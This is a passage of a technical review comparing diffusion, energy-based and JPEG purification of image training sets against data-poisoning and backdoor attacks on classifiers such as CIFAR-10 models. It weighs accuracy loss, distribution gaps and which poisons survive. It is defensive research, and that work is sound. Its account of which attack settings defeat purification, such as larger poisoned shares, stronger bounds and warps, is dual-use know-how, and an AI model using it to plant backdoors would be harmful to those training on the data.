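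Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, measured the downside of extra noise on CIFAR-10. They cleaned the training set with an off-the-shelf diffusion model and ran a version of the Bullseye Polytope attack in which the attacker knew the victim's pretrained network. Noise levels are standard deviations on a pixel scale from −1 to 1.

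| Noise | Attack success | Natural accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 93.5% |
| 0.1 | 4% | 93.3% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 92.6% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 87.5% |
| 1.0 | 1% | 79.2% |

Protection reached its maximum by a noise level of 0.25, which is about the level of Bhat and colleagues' 75 steps. More noise only damaged the images. Victim models trained from scratch were harder to protect, and attacks on them still succeeded 2% to 16% of the time.

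Diffusion sometimes reduces accuracy less than the energy-based model does. When Bhat and colleagues trained classifiers from scratch, natural accuracy was about two points lower with their diffusion purifier than with the energy-based one. When the victim fine-tuned a pretrained network under Bullseye Polytope, accuracy was four points higher with diffusion (91.5% against 87.5%). The energy-based purifier ran for longer in the fine-tuning tests, which may explain the difference.

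### What the proofs guarantee

Three teams have each proved a theorem supporting diffusion purification, but none of the theorems covers the firm's case. Dolatabadi and colleagues designed their method, AVATAR, to undo the availability attacks that people use to protect their own photos. They proved that larger alterations require more noise. Their theorem also limits how far the restored image can be from the clean one, but the squared error it allows is more than twice the average for an image drawn at random from the model's training distribution. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the restored image will still show a recognizable version of the same object.

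*ECLIPSE* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proves that as noise increases, the distributions of poisoned and clean images never move further apart. This is true of any two sets of images, and the same noise also makes frogs harder to tell from trucks. The theorem therefore does not show whether the poison disappears before the content does.

Hong and colleagues provide a certificate. The defender adds noise to the training set, denoises it, trains a classifier, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. If nearly all the classifiers give a test image the same label, no sufficiently small change to the training set could have changed the majority label. Because the denoiser counts as part of the training procedure, this argument should hold for a denoiser trained on any outside images, even unsuitable ones, though a poor denoiser would lower accuracy. The argument would fail if the denoiser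 were trained on the poisoned set, since the attacker could then influence the denoiser too.

The certificate covers only very small changes. With noise of 0.25, a label that wins 99.9% of the votes is safe against a total change of length up to about 0.8. Changing every pixel value of one CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels produces a change of length 3.5 on the same scale, and the firm faces 500 such images. The measured attack success rates are therefore much better evidence for the firm than the certificate.

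### Cleaning only the suspicious images

Because purification damages clean images, Bhat and colleagues ranked images with the energy-based model and purified only those with the highest energy. Against Narcissus with a bound of 16 and 1% of images poisoned, their best setting gave 90.5% accuracy, compared with 86.2% when diffusion purified every image. Attack success was nearly the same, at 5.7% with selective purification and 5.2% with full purification. They found that setting through an extensive search, which a firm without known poisons would struggle to repeat.

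*DATAELIXIR* (Zhou, Lv and colleagues, 2024) uses the diffusion model itself to find poisoned images. It first trains a classifier on the poisoned set, so that the classifier learns the backdoor. It then runs each image through five rounds of noising and restoring, and saves the last ten intermediate images of each round. If an attacker put a trigger on a frog and labelled it "truck", the classifier will label the image a truck while the trigger remains and a frog once it is removed. The method uses this change to detect the poison. It then replaces the image and corrects its label, whereas ordinary purification would remove the trigger but leave the frog labelled "truck".

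Zhou and colleagues used a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 to cut average attack success on that dataset to 1.5%. When they instead used an off-the-shelf model trained on ImageNet against five of the attacks, success stayed below 1% for all five, and accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on average. They did not test Narcissus, which would probably escape detection because a poisoned image of a truck labelled "truck" still matches its label after the trigger is removed.

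### Purifiers that avoid outside data

Some methods get their picture of clean data from the target distribution instead. They differ in how much trusted data they need.

Wang and colleagues' defence, ECLIPSE, needs 2,000 clean images from the same distribution as CIFAR-10, equal in number to 4% of its training set. That is far fewer than the 70,000 public images used to train Bhat and colleagues' purifiers, so a firm with a modest trusted collection could train a diffusion purifier. Wang and colleagues enlarge the collection by duplicating it, because rotating, cropping or blending the images made the defence less reliable. To purify images, ECLIPSE adds noise over 100 steps and restores them, then turns a random 40% grey and adds a little more noise to all of them.

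Across nine availability attacks, ECLIPSE raised the victim model's average accuracy from 27% to 84%. On unpoisoned data, it reduced accuracy from 95% to 90%. Much of the improvement came from the greying and extra noise, since diffusion alone gave an average accuracy of 60% on eight of the attacks.

Wang and colleagues criticise AVATAR for assuming that the defender has the whole clean training set, and they report that ECLIPSE beats it by more than 20 points. But their scores for AVATAR are identical to those for ECLIPSE's own diffusion stage on every attack. They appear to have run AVATAR with a model trained on the same 2,000 images. If so, the comparison does not show how ECLIPSE would fare against a purifier trained on plenty of data. Doubling ECLIPSE's clean images from 2,000 to 4,000 improved its results on four attacks and worsened them on four, one of them by 17 points. Perhaps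 a better-trained model restores fine detail more faithfully, including some of the poison.

Huang, Gong and Reiter (2023), in *Mendata*, ask for a reference set that is only mostly clean, such as the images that an imperfect poison detector has passed. Instead of generating images, their method, Mendata, adds a change δ to each remaining image so that, as a group, these images resemble the reference set. It seeks the changes that minimise

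$$d(P_{purified},\,P_{reference}) + \lambda \sum_j \lVert\delta_j\rVert^2.$$

The distance d is the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to reshape one distribution into the other, as if both were piles of earth. A small neural network estimates it, and the method alternates between improving that estimate and adjusting the images. In the experiments, Huang and colleagues set λ to zero and limited the changes by stopping early. Mendata compares features rather than raw pixels, and the features came from a network trained on ImageNet. The method therefore still uses outside data, but the reference set determines what counts as clean.

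Huang and colleagues tested Mendata on CIFAR-10 against a backdoor version of Gradient Matching, with a bound of 16 and 1% of images poisoned. With a clean reference set of about 5,000 images, attack success fell from 89% to 2.8%, and accuracy fell by less than a point. When a reference set of that size contained about 45 poisons, attack success was 7.5%. With about 135 poisons in a set of 15,000, the same proportion, it was 32%. Reference images go into the victim's training set unpurified, so enlarging the reference set weakens the defence unless the larger set is also cleaner.

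PureVQ-GAN, by Branch and colleagues, requires no trusted data because it learns from the poisoned training set. Its encoder divides a CIFAR-10 image into an 8-by-8 grid and replaces each cell's description with the nearest of 512 learned patterns. A decoder then rebuilds the image from those patterns. During training, a second network learns to distinguish rebuilt images from real ones, which pushes the decoder to produce sharp images. The idea is that a faint poison cannot control which patterns the encoder picks.

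The table compares its results with those Branch and colleagues report for the two older purifiers. Each cell gives attack success, then natural accuracy, in per cent.

| Purifier | Training images | Gradient Matching | Narcissus | Bullseye Polytope, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-based | ImageNet part of CINIC-10 | 1 / 92.98 | 1.39 / 92.92 | 0 / 87.52 |
| Diffusion | ImageNet part of CINIC-10 | 0 / 90.93 | 1.64 / 90.99 | 0 / 91.53 |
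| PureVQ-GAN | CIFAR-10 with 1% poisons | 0 / 92.80 | 1.64 / 94.61 | 0 / 91.43 |

The comparison is uneven, although Branch and colleagues describe the training as the same. Their figures for the older purifiers exactly match Bhat and colleagues' main results, so they are for the versions trained on ImageNet images. Branch and colleagues also pass test images through the purifier, which Bhat and colleagues do not do.

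PureVQ-GAN's advantage is also limited to accuracy in the Narcissus column. Its accuracy there is 1.8 points higher than under Gradient Matching, while an undefended classifier scores almost the same on both. Changing which 1% of the set is poisoned should not affect how well a purifier preserves clean images, so some other setting may have changed between the two tests.

PureVQ-GAN may benefit particularly from training on the target images. It represents each image by choosing one of 512 patterns for each of 64 cells, which takes 72 bytes, whereas the pixel values take 3,072. Yet Branch and colleagues report almost lossless reconstruction, with a typical error of about 2.5 levels per pixel value. This may be because the network, which has 300 million parameters, partly memorised the 50,000 training images. A version trained on public images could not memorise the firm's pictures. Training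 PureVQ-GAN on the ImageNet images would show how much the choice of data contributes.

### Large pretrained generators

Recent work on purifying large photographs mostly concerns people who alter their pictures to stop others from training a generator on them. Here purification is the attack rather than the defence, but the technical problem is similar. *Fragile by Design* (2025) tested such protections against DiffPure, an existing diffusion purifier, at its default strength of 50 steps. Two protections that had previously worked well failed completely against it.

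*DP^2-VL* (2026) covers models that process both images and text. In its tests, 100 steps of DiffPure noticeably weakened the protection. Longer runs added little, possibly because they also distorted the content, which is the same trade-off as in the Gaussian example. JPEG compression removed less of the protection than DiffPure did, so the trained model removed some protection that a fixed rule for discarding fine detail left in place.

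A generator can also be its own purifier. *Universal Adversarial Purification with DDIM Metric Loss for Stable Diffusion* (2026) builds on the observation that Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, reproduces clean images accurately and altered ones poorly. The method converts an image into the generator's internal representation, regenerates the image from it, and adjusts the representation to reduce the mismatch between the two images. This mismatch works much like the energy in an energy-based model.

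*Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) presents an alteration that remains effective after diffusion purification, although designing it required full access to the models involved.

*Poisoned-MRAG* (2025), which presents an attack on systems that look up images and text in a database before answering a question, most clearly shows the drawbacks of purification at scale. Running a diffusion purifier over all 335,135 images in the database took about 23 hours on four A100 processors, or roughly one processor-second per image. Purification reduced the rate of attacker-chosen answers by 66 percentage points when the attacker had altered the images themselves, but by only 4 points for a version of the attack that did not rely on altered pixels. Even with no attack under way, it reduced the system's accuracy from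 82% to 70%.

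## What accuracy is lost as public and target data grow apart

Most of the purifiers described so far were trained on ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, which is an easy case. Bhat and colleagues tested larger differences by training purifiers on nine image sets, including textures, faces and flowers, and using each one to clean CIFAR-10 images. To rank the sets by their difference from CIFAR-10, they needed a way to measure it.

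### The Fréchet Inception Distance

They chose the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017 to score image generators. The calculation begins by running every image in both sets through Inception, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and recording 2,048 features for each image. It then takes the mean μ of each set's features and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each feature varies and which features vary together. With P for the public data and T for the target data,

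$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_P-\mu_T\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_P+\Sigma_T-2(\Sigma_P\Sigma_T)^{1/2}\bigr),$$

where Tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. If there were only one feature, with means m and standard deviations s, the formula would reduce to

$$(m_P-m_T)^2 + (s_P-s_T)^2.$$

The FID is zero when the two sets have the same means and covariances, and it has no upper limit.

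Two different sets can have an FID of zero, because the formula treats both as normal distributions (bell curves). For example, a feature that is −1 half the time and +1 the other half has the same mean and variance as one that follows a standard bell curve. The FID also ignores labels, so swapping all the "cat" and "dog" labels would leave it unchanged. Finally, it depends on the features of a single network, Inception, which was trained to recognise objects. Those features may respond only weakly to fine pixel detail, which is mostly what a purifier changes.

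For purification, the most serious problem may be that the FID is symmetric. Suppose the target data has a standard deviation of 2 along some direction, and the firm can choose between two public sets with the same mean as the target but standard deviations of 3 and 1. Both have an FID of 1. In the earlier illustration of diffusion, the purifier kept s²/(s² + v) of an image's content along each direction, where s² was the variance of the public data and v that of the added noise. With v = 1, a purifier trained on the more varied set keeps 90% of the content, one trained on the less varied set keeps 50%, and one trained on the target data itself would keep 80%. A broad public set should therefore damage the firm's images less than a narrow one at the same FID, although it would also leave more of any poison along the same direction.

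### Nine training sets, one target

Bhat and colleagues used the Narcissus attack. An undefended classifier had a natural accuracy of 94.89%. They plotted most results in a chart and gave exact accuracies for only some purifiers, so a dash in the table marks a result that appears only in the chart. The last two rows are for diffusion models that other people had published on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site.

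| Purifier's training images | FID from CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, energy-based (%) | Accuracy, diffusion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | – | – |
| ImageNet part of CINIC-10 | 17 | 92.92 | 90.99 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet (cats and dogs) | 43 | – | – |
| FGVC-Aircraft (aircraft) | 100 | – | – |
| Office-Home (everyday objects) | 100 | – | 87.32 |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 107 | – | 88.35 |
| Describable Textures | 137 | – | – |
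| LFW (faces) | 145 | – | – |
| Flowers-102 (flowers) | 152 | – | – |
| Butterflies (ready-made model) | not given | not tested | 87.79 |
| Anime (ready-made model) | not given | not tested | 90.91 |

Attack success was between 1.4% and 1.8% for every purifier with a published figure, and Bhat and colleagues report that protection held up across all nine datasets. Accuracy depended more on the training data than protection did. They describe the energy-based model's loss of accuracy as slight, even when it was trained only on images of flowers or faces, and the diffusion model's loss as more significant.

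With the diffusion model, the classifier's reported accuracy was 3.9 points lower than with no defence when the public data was ImageNet images, the closest outside data available. The loss was 6.5 points with Food-101 and 7.6 with Office-Home. More than half of the loss with these more distant sets would therefore have occurred even with the ImageNet images. The larger distribution gap added 2.6 points for Food-101 and 3.7 for Office-Home.

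The diffusion model's larger loss of accuracy is probably due to how it adds noise. Bhat and colleagues point out that the diffusion model depends heavily on what remains of the image after the noise, while the energy-based model keeps its output closer to the original image as the number of steps grows. The diffusion model adds all its noise at once, which hides some details completely, and then fills them in from what it learned about food or furniture. The energy-based model adds a little noise at a time and corrects the image after each addition, so it has less to fill in.

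FID predicts the accuracy loss poorly in this experiment. Food-101 is slightly further from CIFAR-10 than Office-Home is, yet it gave an accuracy one point higher. This may be because Food-101 is larger, with 101,000 images compared with about 15,500 in Office-Home. FGVC-Aircraft has the same FID as Office-Home, even though it contains only aircraft and one of CIFAR-10's ten classes is airplanes. CIFAR-10's distance to itself should be zero, but its score is 8, which suggests that the calculation used different samples or processed the images differently. Small differences between scores therefore probably mean little.

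The anime model's result is the hardest to explain. It was trained on drawings, which most people would consider less like CIFAR-10 than photographs of food are, but its accuracy was within 0.1 points of the ImageNet purifier's. It was also a standard diffusion model trained on the full noise schedule, which lowered accuracy by 0.9 points in the earlier comparison of schedules. The ready-made models may differ from the others in network design, length of training or number of images, and any of these could affect accuracy as much as the subject of the images. A cleaner experiment would train one design on equal numbers of images from each source.

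### Larger losses on harder targets

Bhat and colleagues also defended classifiers for three tasks on which natural accuracy was lower to begin with. The table compares the results with those for CIFAR-10 under the same attacks. It includes JPEG compression, which is not trained on any data and so has no distribution gap.

| Target and attack | No defence | Energy-based | Diffusion | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
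| CIFAR-10, Gradient Matching | 94.84 | 92.98 | 90.93 | 90.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Gradient Matching | 65.20 | 63.27 | 50.50 | 60.01 |
| CIFAR-10, Narcissus | 94.89 | 92.92 | 90.99 | 92.94 |
| CINIC-10, Narcissus | 86.32 | 82.37 | 79.35 | 81.06 |
| "CIFAR-100", Bullseye Polytope | 70.09 | 64.98 | 54.53 | 50.42 |

All figures are natural accuracy in per cent. JPEG quality was 75 for Narcissus and a much harsher 25 for the other attacks, so JPEG results can be compared only between rows with the same setting.

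**Tiny ImageNet.** Both purifiers were trained on Caltech-256. The energy-based one lowered accuracy by 1.9 points, the same as on CIFAR-10, but the diffusion one lowered it by 14.7 points, almost four times as much as on CIFAR-10. The distribution gap may not be the cause, because several other things changed as well. Tiny ImageNet has many more classes (200 in the full dataset, although Bhat and colleagues describe the test as having 100), so the classifier has to make finer distinctions. Its images are 64 pixels wide instead of 32. Caltech-256 has only about 30,000 images, less than half as many as the ImageNet part of CINIC-10. The victim network was also deeper.

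The other defences help narrow down the cause. JPEG lowered accuracy by 4.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.2 on Tiny ImageNet, so a harder task does not necessarily make every kind of damage worse. Higher resolution also seems an unlikely cause. If anything, it should make the same noise less harmful, because an object covers more pixels and neighbouring pixels carry overlapping information. However, FRIENDS, a defence that adds specially chosen noise to each training image and uses no outside data, lowered accuracy by 3.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 22.5 on Tiny ImageNet, with large differences between runs. Heavy losses on Tiny ImageNet can therefore occur without any distribution gap. Perhaps classifiers for this dataset generally train poorly on noisy images. Bhat and colleagues did not include a diffusion purifier trained on held-out Tiny ImageNet pictures, which would show how much of the 14.7-point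 loss is due to Caltech-256.

The target data in the test that Bhat and colleagues label "CIFAR-100" is almost certainly CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, not the 100 they describe. They took the poisons from a benchmark that Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues introduced in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) to standardise comparisons of poisoning attacks. According to Aghakhani and colleagues, the benchmark's victim model starts from a network trained on CIFAR-100 and trains a new final layer on 250 CIFAR-10 images from each class. Up to 25 of those 2,500 images can be poisons, which matches the 1% that Bhat and colleagues give. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well the defence would protect a 100-class classifier.

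Pooladzandi and colleagues ran the same test with energy-based purifiers trained on three different datasets. Natural accuracy was 64.5% with the purifier trained on CIFAR-10, 64.4% with the one trained on CINIC-10 and 65.0% with the one trained only on ImageNet images. The purifier trained on the target distribution did no better than the others, so almost all of the five-point loss must come from purification itself rather than the distribution gap.

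The victim's set-up probably explains why purification reduced accuracy so much here. The borrowed network was trained on ordinary images and its weights are fixed, so it cannot adapt to slightly distorted ones. The final layer then learns from the features of 2,500 purified images but has to classify unpurified ones. JPEG did even more harm under these conditions. Even at quality 85, the mildest setting compared, it lowered accuracy by 12 points, compared with 1.5 points for a classifier trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 under Narcissus. There is no matching set of diffusion purifiers, so the causes of diffusion's 15.6-point loss remain unclear.

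### Which data trained the CINIC-10 purifier?

Two papers disagree about the training data for the energy-based purifier in the CINIC-10 row. Pooladzandi and colleagues say it was trained on CINIC-10's validation images, while Bhat and colleagues say it was trained on CIFAR-10. The conference version of Bhat and colleagues' paper repeats the preprint's claim, so it does not resolve the disagreement.

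The conflict matters less than it seems because of how CINIC-10 is composed. *Tom* (2021), a paper on training algorithms, describes the dataset as having equal parts for training, validation and testing, so each part has 90,000 images, about 20,000 of them from CIFAR-10. If the purifier was trained on the validation part, it shared no training images with the victim, but both sets came from the same distribution and there was no gap to measure. If it was trained on all of CIFAR-10, its data included clean copies of about a fifth of the victim's training images. Only a purifier trained on CIFAR-10 images from outside the victim's training set would have properly tested outside data, and even then the gap would have been small.

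A purifier trained only on CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy less on CIFAR-10 images than on ImageNet images, probably because the ImageNet images are easier to degrade. Pooladzandi and colleagues report that the accuracy of the CINIC-10 classifiers fell by 2.2 points on CIFAR-10 images alone, from 94.2% to 92.0%, and by four points on the whole test set. This implies a loss of about 4.4 points on the ImageNet images. The purifier's training data could explain the difference, but JPEG compression, which isn't trained on any dataset, also did less damage on CIFAR-10. At the same quality setting, it lowered accuracy by 2.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.3 on CINIC-10.

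The CINIC-10 figures should therefore not count as evidence for or against a loss of accuracy from the distribution gap. Of the results on harder targets, only the mislabelled CIFAR-100 test compares purifiers trained on different data, and it showed no loss of accuracy from using outside images.

### What theory can say about the gap

The work discussed here contains no theorem for purifiers that gives the most accuracy a firm could lose, based on the distance between a public dataset and its own. Two results come close, but both concern adversarial robustness, a classifier's ability to withstand small alterations that an attacker makes to test images.

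*Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) considers classifiers trained on a proxy distribution, such as the output of an image generator, and then used on real data. Define a classifier's average robustness R as the average distance from an image to the nearest image that the classifier gets wrong. The paper proves that R can't differ between two distributions by more than their conditional Wasserstein distance. In symbols, for a classifier h,

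$$\lvert R(h,P)-R(h,T)\rvert \;\le\; \sum_y p(y)\,W(P_y,\,T_y),$$

where p(y) is the share of images in class y, and W is the least average distance one has to move the public images of that class to turn them into the target images of that class.

Moving an image by some distance changes its robustness, meaning its distance from the nearest misclassified image, by at most the same amount. If one pairs each public image with a target image of the same class, such as a truck with a truck, the average change in robustness cannot exceed the average distance within the pairs. The argument requires both datasets to be labelled and to have the same classes in the same proportions. It holds for any classifier, however it was trained.

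The paper tested the bound on artificial data with ten classes, each a normal distribution in 128 dimensions. The researchers trained a small network to be robust on one version of the data, then shifted the class means and covariances to create others. The change in robustness always stayed below the bound. They used the version of the Wasserstein distance that averages squared movements, because it has an exact formula for normal distributions. The FID applies the same formula to Inception features, with all the classes pooled.

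The bound does not help much with flowers or faces. Flowers-102 has no trucks or frogs to pair with CIFAR-10's, so the conditional distance is undefined. For photographs with matching classes, such as the ImageNet part of CINIC-10, one could calculate the distance in pixels, but it would be so large that the bound would allow robustness to disappear completely. A poison with a perturbation bound of 8 moves a CIFAR-10 image a distance of at most 1.7, whereas two different photographs of trucks are typically many times further apart.

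More fundamentally, the theorem concerns one fixed classifier tested on different data. A purifier is not a classifier, and the public images affect the victim only through the purifier's changes to the training set. The theorem can still apply to a clean dataset and its purified version. Purification moves each image from x to Ψ(x) and keeps its label, so the conditional distance between the two datasets is at most the average of ‖x − Ψ(x)‖, the damage that Pooladzandi and colleagues measured. That limits how much any given classifier's robustness can differ between them. It doesn't show how the damage depends on the choice of public data, which is what the firm wants to know, and it applies to robustness, not natural accuracy.

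Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied a different use of outside data in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data*. A robust classifier needs more training examples than an ordinary one, and they asked how far unlabelled images from a shifted distribution can make up the shortage. They proved upper and lower bounds on the benefit for broad families of distributions and classifiers. They also found settings in which shifted data helps more than data from the same distribution as the labelled examples.

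For example, suppose two classes have bell-shaped distributions centred on −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that goes by the sign labels 84% of examples correctly. If the outside data has centres at −2 and +2 and the same spread, the same rule labels 98% correctly. Using the rule to label extra training examples would therefore produce far fewer mistakes with the outside data. The benefit depends on both datasets separating their classes along the same direction. Deng and colleagues likewise studied cases where the two domains share some structure, such as sparsity (only a few features matter). In experiments on CIFAR-10, CINIC-10 and SVHN (a set of photographed house numbers), adding unlabelled outside images made classifiers substantially more robust.

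In that work, the outside images train the classifier directly. In purification, they train only the purifier, which learns from them what natural pictures look like, not where the boundary between frogs and trucks lies. The theorems therefore cannot explain why purifiers trained on ImageNet images sometimes preserved slightly more accuracy than those trained on CIFAR-10. They do show that closer data isn't always better, which is a reason not to choose a public dataset by its FID alone.

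The firm can measure how much accuracy it loses by purifying its data. It can set aside a few thousand of its scraped images, train one classifier on the rest as they are and another on purified copies, and compare the two on the images it set aside. If 1% of the images set aside are poisoned, each accuracy figure will be off by at most about one percentage point. The firm could repeat this with a purifier trained on each of several public datasets and keep the one that lowers accuracy least. It cannot test protection this way, because it doesn't know which attack, if any, its data contains.

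## Which poisons are removed and which survive

Because the firm cannot measure protection on its own data, it has to rely on published tests against known attacks. Bhat and colleagues' purifiers cut the average success rate of the standard Narcissus attack (1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, with a bound of 8) from 44% to between 1% and 2%. The purifiers did much worse against stronger versions of the attack.

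### Stronger versions of Narcissus

An attacker can strengthen Narcissus by poisoning more images or by making the pattern more intense. Bhat and colleagues tested these changes separately and then together, raising the poisoned share to 10% and the perturbation bound to 16. Each cell below gives the attack's success rate in per cent, averaged over the ten possible target classes, with the worst class in brackets.

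| Poisoned share and bound | No defence | Energy-based | Diffusion | Alternating the two | JPEG, quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 8 | 40 (90) | 1.6 (3.0) | 1.7 (3.2) | 1.7 (3.3) | 1.8 (3.5) |
| 10%, 8 | 96 (100) | 52 (100) | 6.4 (16) | 3.8 (7.7) | 17 (34) |
| 1%, 16 | 84 (97) | 7.4 (17) | 5.2 (13) | 5.0 (11) | 12 (37) |
| 10%, 16 | 99 (100) | 78 (91) | 69 (89) | 54 (81) | 79 (92) |

The undefended rate in the first row is 40% instead of 44%, apparently because these figures come from a separate set of training runs.

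The attacker chooses the class, so the worst class matters more to the firm than the average. With 10% of images poisoned at a bound of 8, the energy-based purifier halved the average success rate, but for at least one class the backdoor still worked on nearly every image. Diffusion performed far better. When the attacker combined the larger share of poisoned images with the stronger pattern, no method gave useful protection.

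Narcissus alters only images of the attacker's own class, so poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10 means altering every truck in the training set. This probably explains much of the energy-based purifier's failure. Purification weakens a pattern but leaves a remnant. If only 500 of the 5,000 trucks carry that remnant, the classifier still has to learn from wheels and cabs to recognise the rest, but if every truck and no other image carries it, even a faint remnant is a perfectly reliable clue. After deployment, the firm doesn't purify the images it receives, so the attacker can show the classifier the trigger at full strength. A higher bound also makes the remnant stronger. In the simplified energy model used earlier, purification leaves the same fraction of the poison whatever its size, so doubling the bound doubles what is left.

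Without a defence, the attack on a whole class lowered natural accuracy from 93.6% to 84.6%, which could expose it. The drop is about what one would expect if the classifier stopped recognising nearly all ordinary images of that class. The firm would notice only if it tested the classifier on fresh photographs, because any truck images it had held out from the scraped set would carry the pattern too.

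Controlling 10% of the data is much easier when the training set is small. In one of Bhat and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, 50 poisons among 500 images were enough for a 33% success rate. Both purifiers cut this to about 2%, with the worst class below 4%. The energy-based purifier ran for 1,000 steps in this test instead of 150, which may explain why it worked here but failed against the same 10% share when the victim model was trained from scratch. Protection varied more between classes when the victim used MobileNetV2, a smaller network. The average success rates stayed below 4%, but the worst class reached 19% with the energy-based purifier and 17% with diffusion.

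### Combining the two purifiers

Bhat and colleagues tried three ways of combining their models. The simplest applies 150 Langevin updates and then 75 diffusion steps. The second, shown in the table, repeats a sequence of 10 Langevin updates and 50 diffusion steps five times. The third is the selective method described earlier, which here applies 125 diffusion steps to the half of the images with the highest energy.

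Alternating gave the lowest average success rate in all three stronger settings, probably because it adds noise in smaller portions. On the usual schedule, 50 diffusion steps add noise of about 22 levels, while 75 steps add 32, so each round hides less of the picture. Five rounds still disturb the poison more than a single pass of 75 steps, and the Langevin updates between rounds move the image back towards natural-looking ones.

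With 10% of images poisoned at a bound of 8, running one model after the other left a 10.4% attack success rate, compared with 6.4% for diffusion alone, though the results varied so much between classes that the difference may be chance. The selective method left 6.5% in that setting and 69% when the bound rose to 16. One weakness of this method is that any poisoned image with fairly low energy goes into training unchanged.

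Like the selective method, the alternating method needed an extensive search for good settings, and Bhat and colleagues ran that search against Narcissus itself. A firm facing an unknown attack should therefore expect somewhat less protection from these combinations than the table suggests.

### What the learned model adds to JPEG

JPEG compression needs no training data, so it is a useful baseline for purifiers. If it stops an attack as well as a purifier does, the purifier's success shows little about what it learned from its training images. The next table compares purification with JPEG compression at a mild setting (quality 75) and a harsh one (quality 25). Figures in brackets are again for the worst class. The Bullseye Polytope rows have no worst-class figure because that attack targets single images.

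| Attack and victim | No defence | Energy-based | Diffusion | JPEG 75 | JPEG 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus, CIFAR-10, from scratch | 44 (94) | 1.4 (2.5) | 1.6 (2.8) | 1.8 (4.1) | 1.7 (3.4) |
| Narcissus, CIFAR-10, fine-tuning | 33 (98) | 2.0 (3.9) | 1.9 (3.4) | 18 (86) | 3.0 (13) |
| Narcissus, CINIC-10, from scratch | 62 (91) | 7.7 (29) | 4.8 (7.7) | 18.9 (92) | not tested |
| Bullseye Polytope, new final layer | 94 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
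| Same, attacker knows the network | 98 | 6 | 9 | 36 | 8 |

Mild JPEG compression is almost as good as either purifier in the first row but fails badly in the others. On CINIC-10 it gave the worst-case class no protection. To save computing time, Bhat and colleagues reused the setting that had worked best on CIFAR-10, so stronger compression might have done better. This result shows the firm cannot choose a JPEG setting on one dataset and rely on it for another, and it has no way to check the choice on its own data.

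Harsh JPEG compression came close to the purifiers in most of these tests, though it lowered natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about three points more than the energy-based model did. With 10% of images poisoned at a bound of 8, it let through 17% of attacks on average, compared with 52% for the energy-based model. Diffusion was the only single model that beat JPEG in all three of the stronger settings. When the attacker raised only the share of poisoned images or only the bound, attacks succeeded less than half as often against diffusion as against JPEG.

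The learned models therefore improve protection less than the headline figures indicate. Against the standard Narcissus attack, they do almost nothing that mild compression cannot. Compared with compression, they need less adjustment from one task to the next, and diffusion also withstands stronger attacks.

This also weakens the evidence on outside data. Bhat and colleagues compared nine training sets, including flowers and faces, and found that protection held up with all of them, but they used the standard attack. A purifier that had learned little beyond blurring fine detail could have passed that test. It is not known whether a purifier trained on flowers would still stop Narcissus at a bound of 16.

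### Patches, blurs and warps

The poisons discussed so far all add a faint pattern to an image. A purifier works well against them because small changes to the pixels are enough to disrupt the pattern. Other attacks alter images in ways that small changes cannot easily undo.

A visible patch is the simplest example, because a black-and-white sticker can change a pixel value by up to 255 levels and noise of 32 levels does not hide it. Bhat and colleagues show sample images with a Narcissus pattern strengthened to 64 levels. The energy-based model had difficulty removing the pattern even after 500 steps. Diffusion broke up more of it but also damaged the picture. The paper gives no attack success rates for this case.

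In *NAPPure*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested purifiers against several kinds of image alteration. They attacked trained classifiers at test time, tailoring each alteration to the image and the defence. The table gives the percentage of attacked images that the classifier still labelled correctly, first on GTSRB, a set of photographs of 43 kinds of traffic sign, and then on CIFAR-10. DiffPure is the diffusion purifier mentioned earlier. LM moves an image directly towards more probable ones, much as an energy-based model does.

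| Alteration | No defence | DiffPure | LM | NAPPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added pattern | 3 / 0 | 61 / 79 | 79 / 70 | 83 / 83 |
| Blur | 57 / 10 | 62 / 59 | 53 / 60 | 87 / 66 |
| Patch of 7 by 7 pixels | 14 / 11 | 46 / 70 | 14 / 36 | 74 / 77 |
| Warp | 2 / 0 | 22 / 23 | 9 / 13 | 51 / 48 |

Added patterns and warps are the fairest to compare because both fooled the undefended classifiers almost every time. The standard purifiers rescued 61% to 79% of the images with added patterns but only 9% to 23% of the warped ones. LM did not help against patches on traffic signs. All the purifiers were trained on the classifier's own dataset, so a distribution gap cannot explain these failures, and outside data closer to that dataset would not have prevented them.

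A warp shifts parts of the picture slightly, as if it were printed on rubber and stretched. If a sharp black-and-white edge runs from top to bottom of a CIFAR-10 image, moving it sideways by one pixel changes 32 pixels completely. With pixel values from 0 to 1, that is a change of length 9.8, nearly six times the maximum that a bound of 8 allows, even though a person would hardly notice the warp. Nan and colleagues suggest that plausible images of several classes may lie within such a distance, so a purifier that searches nearby for a more natural picture can end up with the wrong object.

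They make the argument precise by treating purification as a search for both the clean image x and the alteration ε that together best explain the received image r. The search maximises

$$\log p(x) + \log p(\varepsilon) + \log p(r \mid x,\varepsilon).$$

The first term favours natural images, the second favours plausible alterations, and the third requires the image and alteration together to reproduce what the defender received. If the attacker added ε to the image, then setting ε = r − x satisfies the third term for any image x. If all such additions are equally plausible, the second term is constant and only log p(x) remains, which is the quantity LM maximises. A standard purifier is therefore built on the assumption that the attacker added a pattern to the image.

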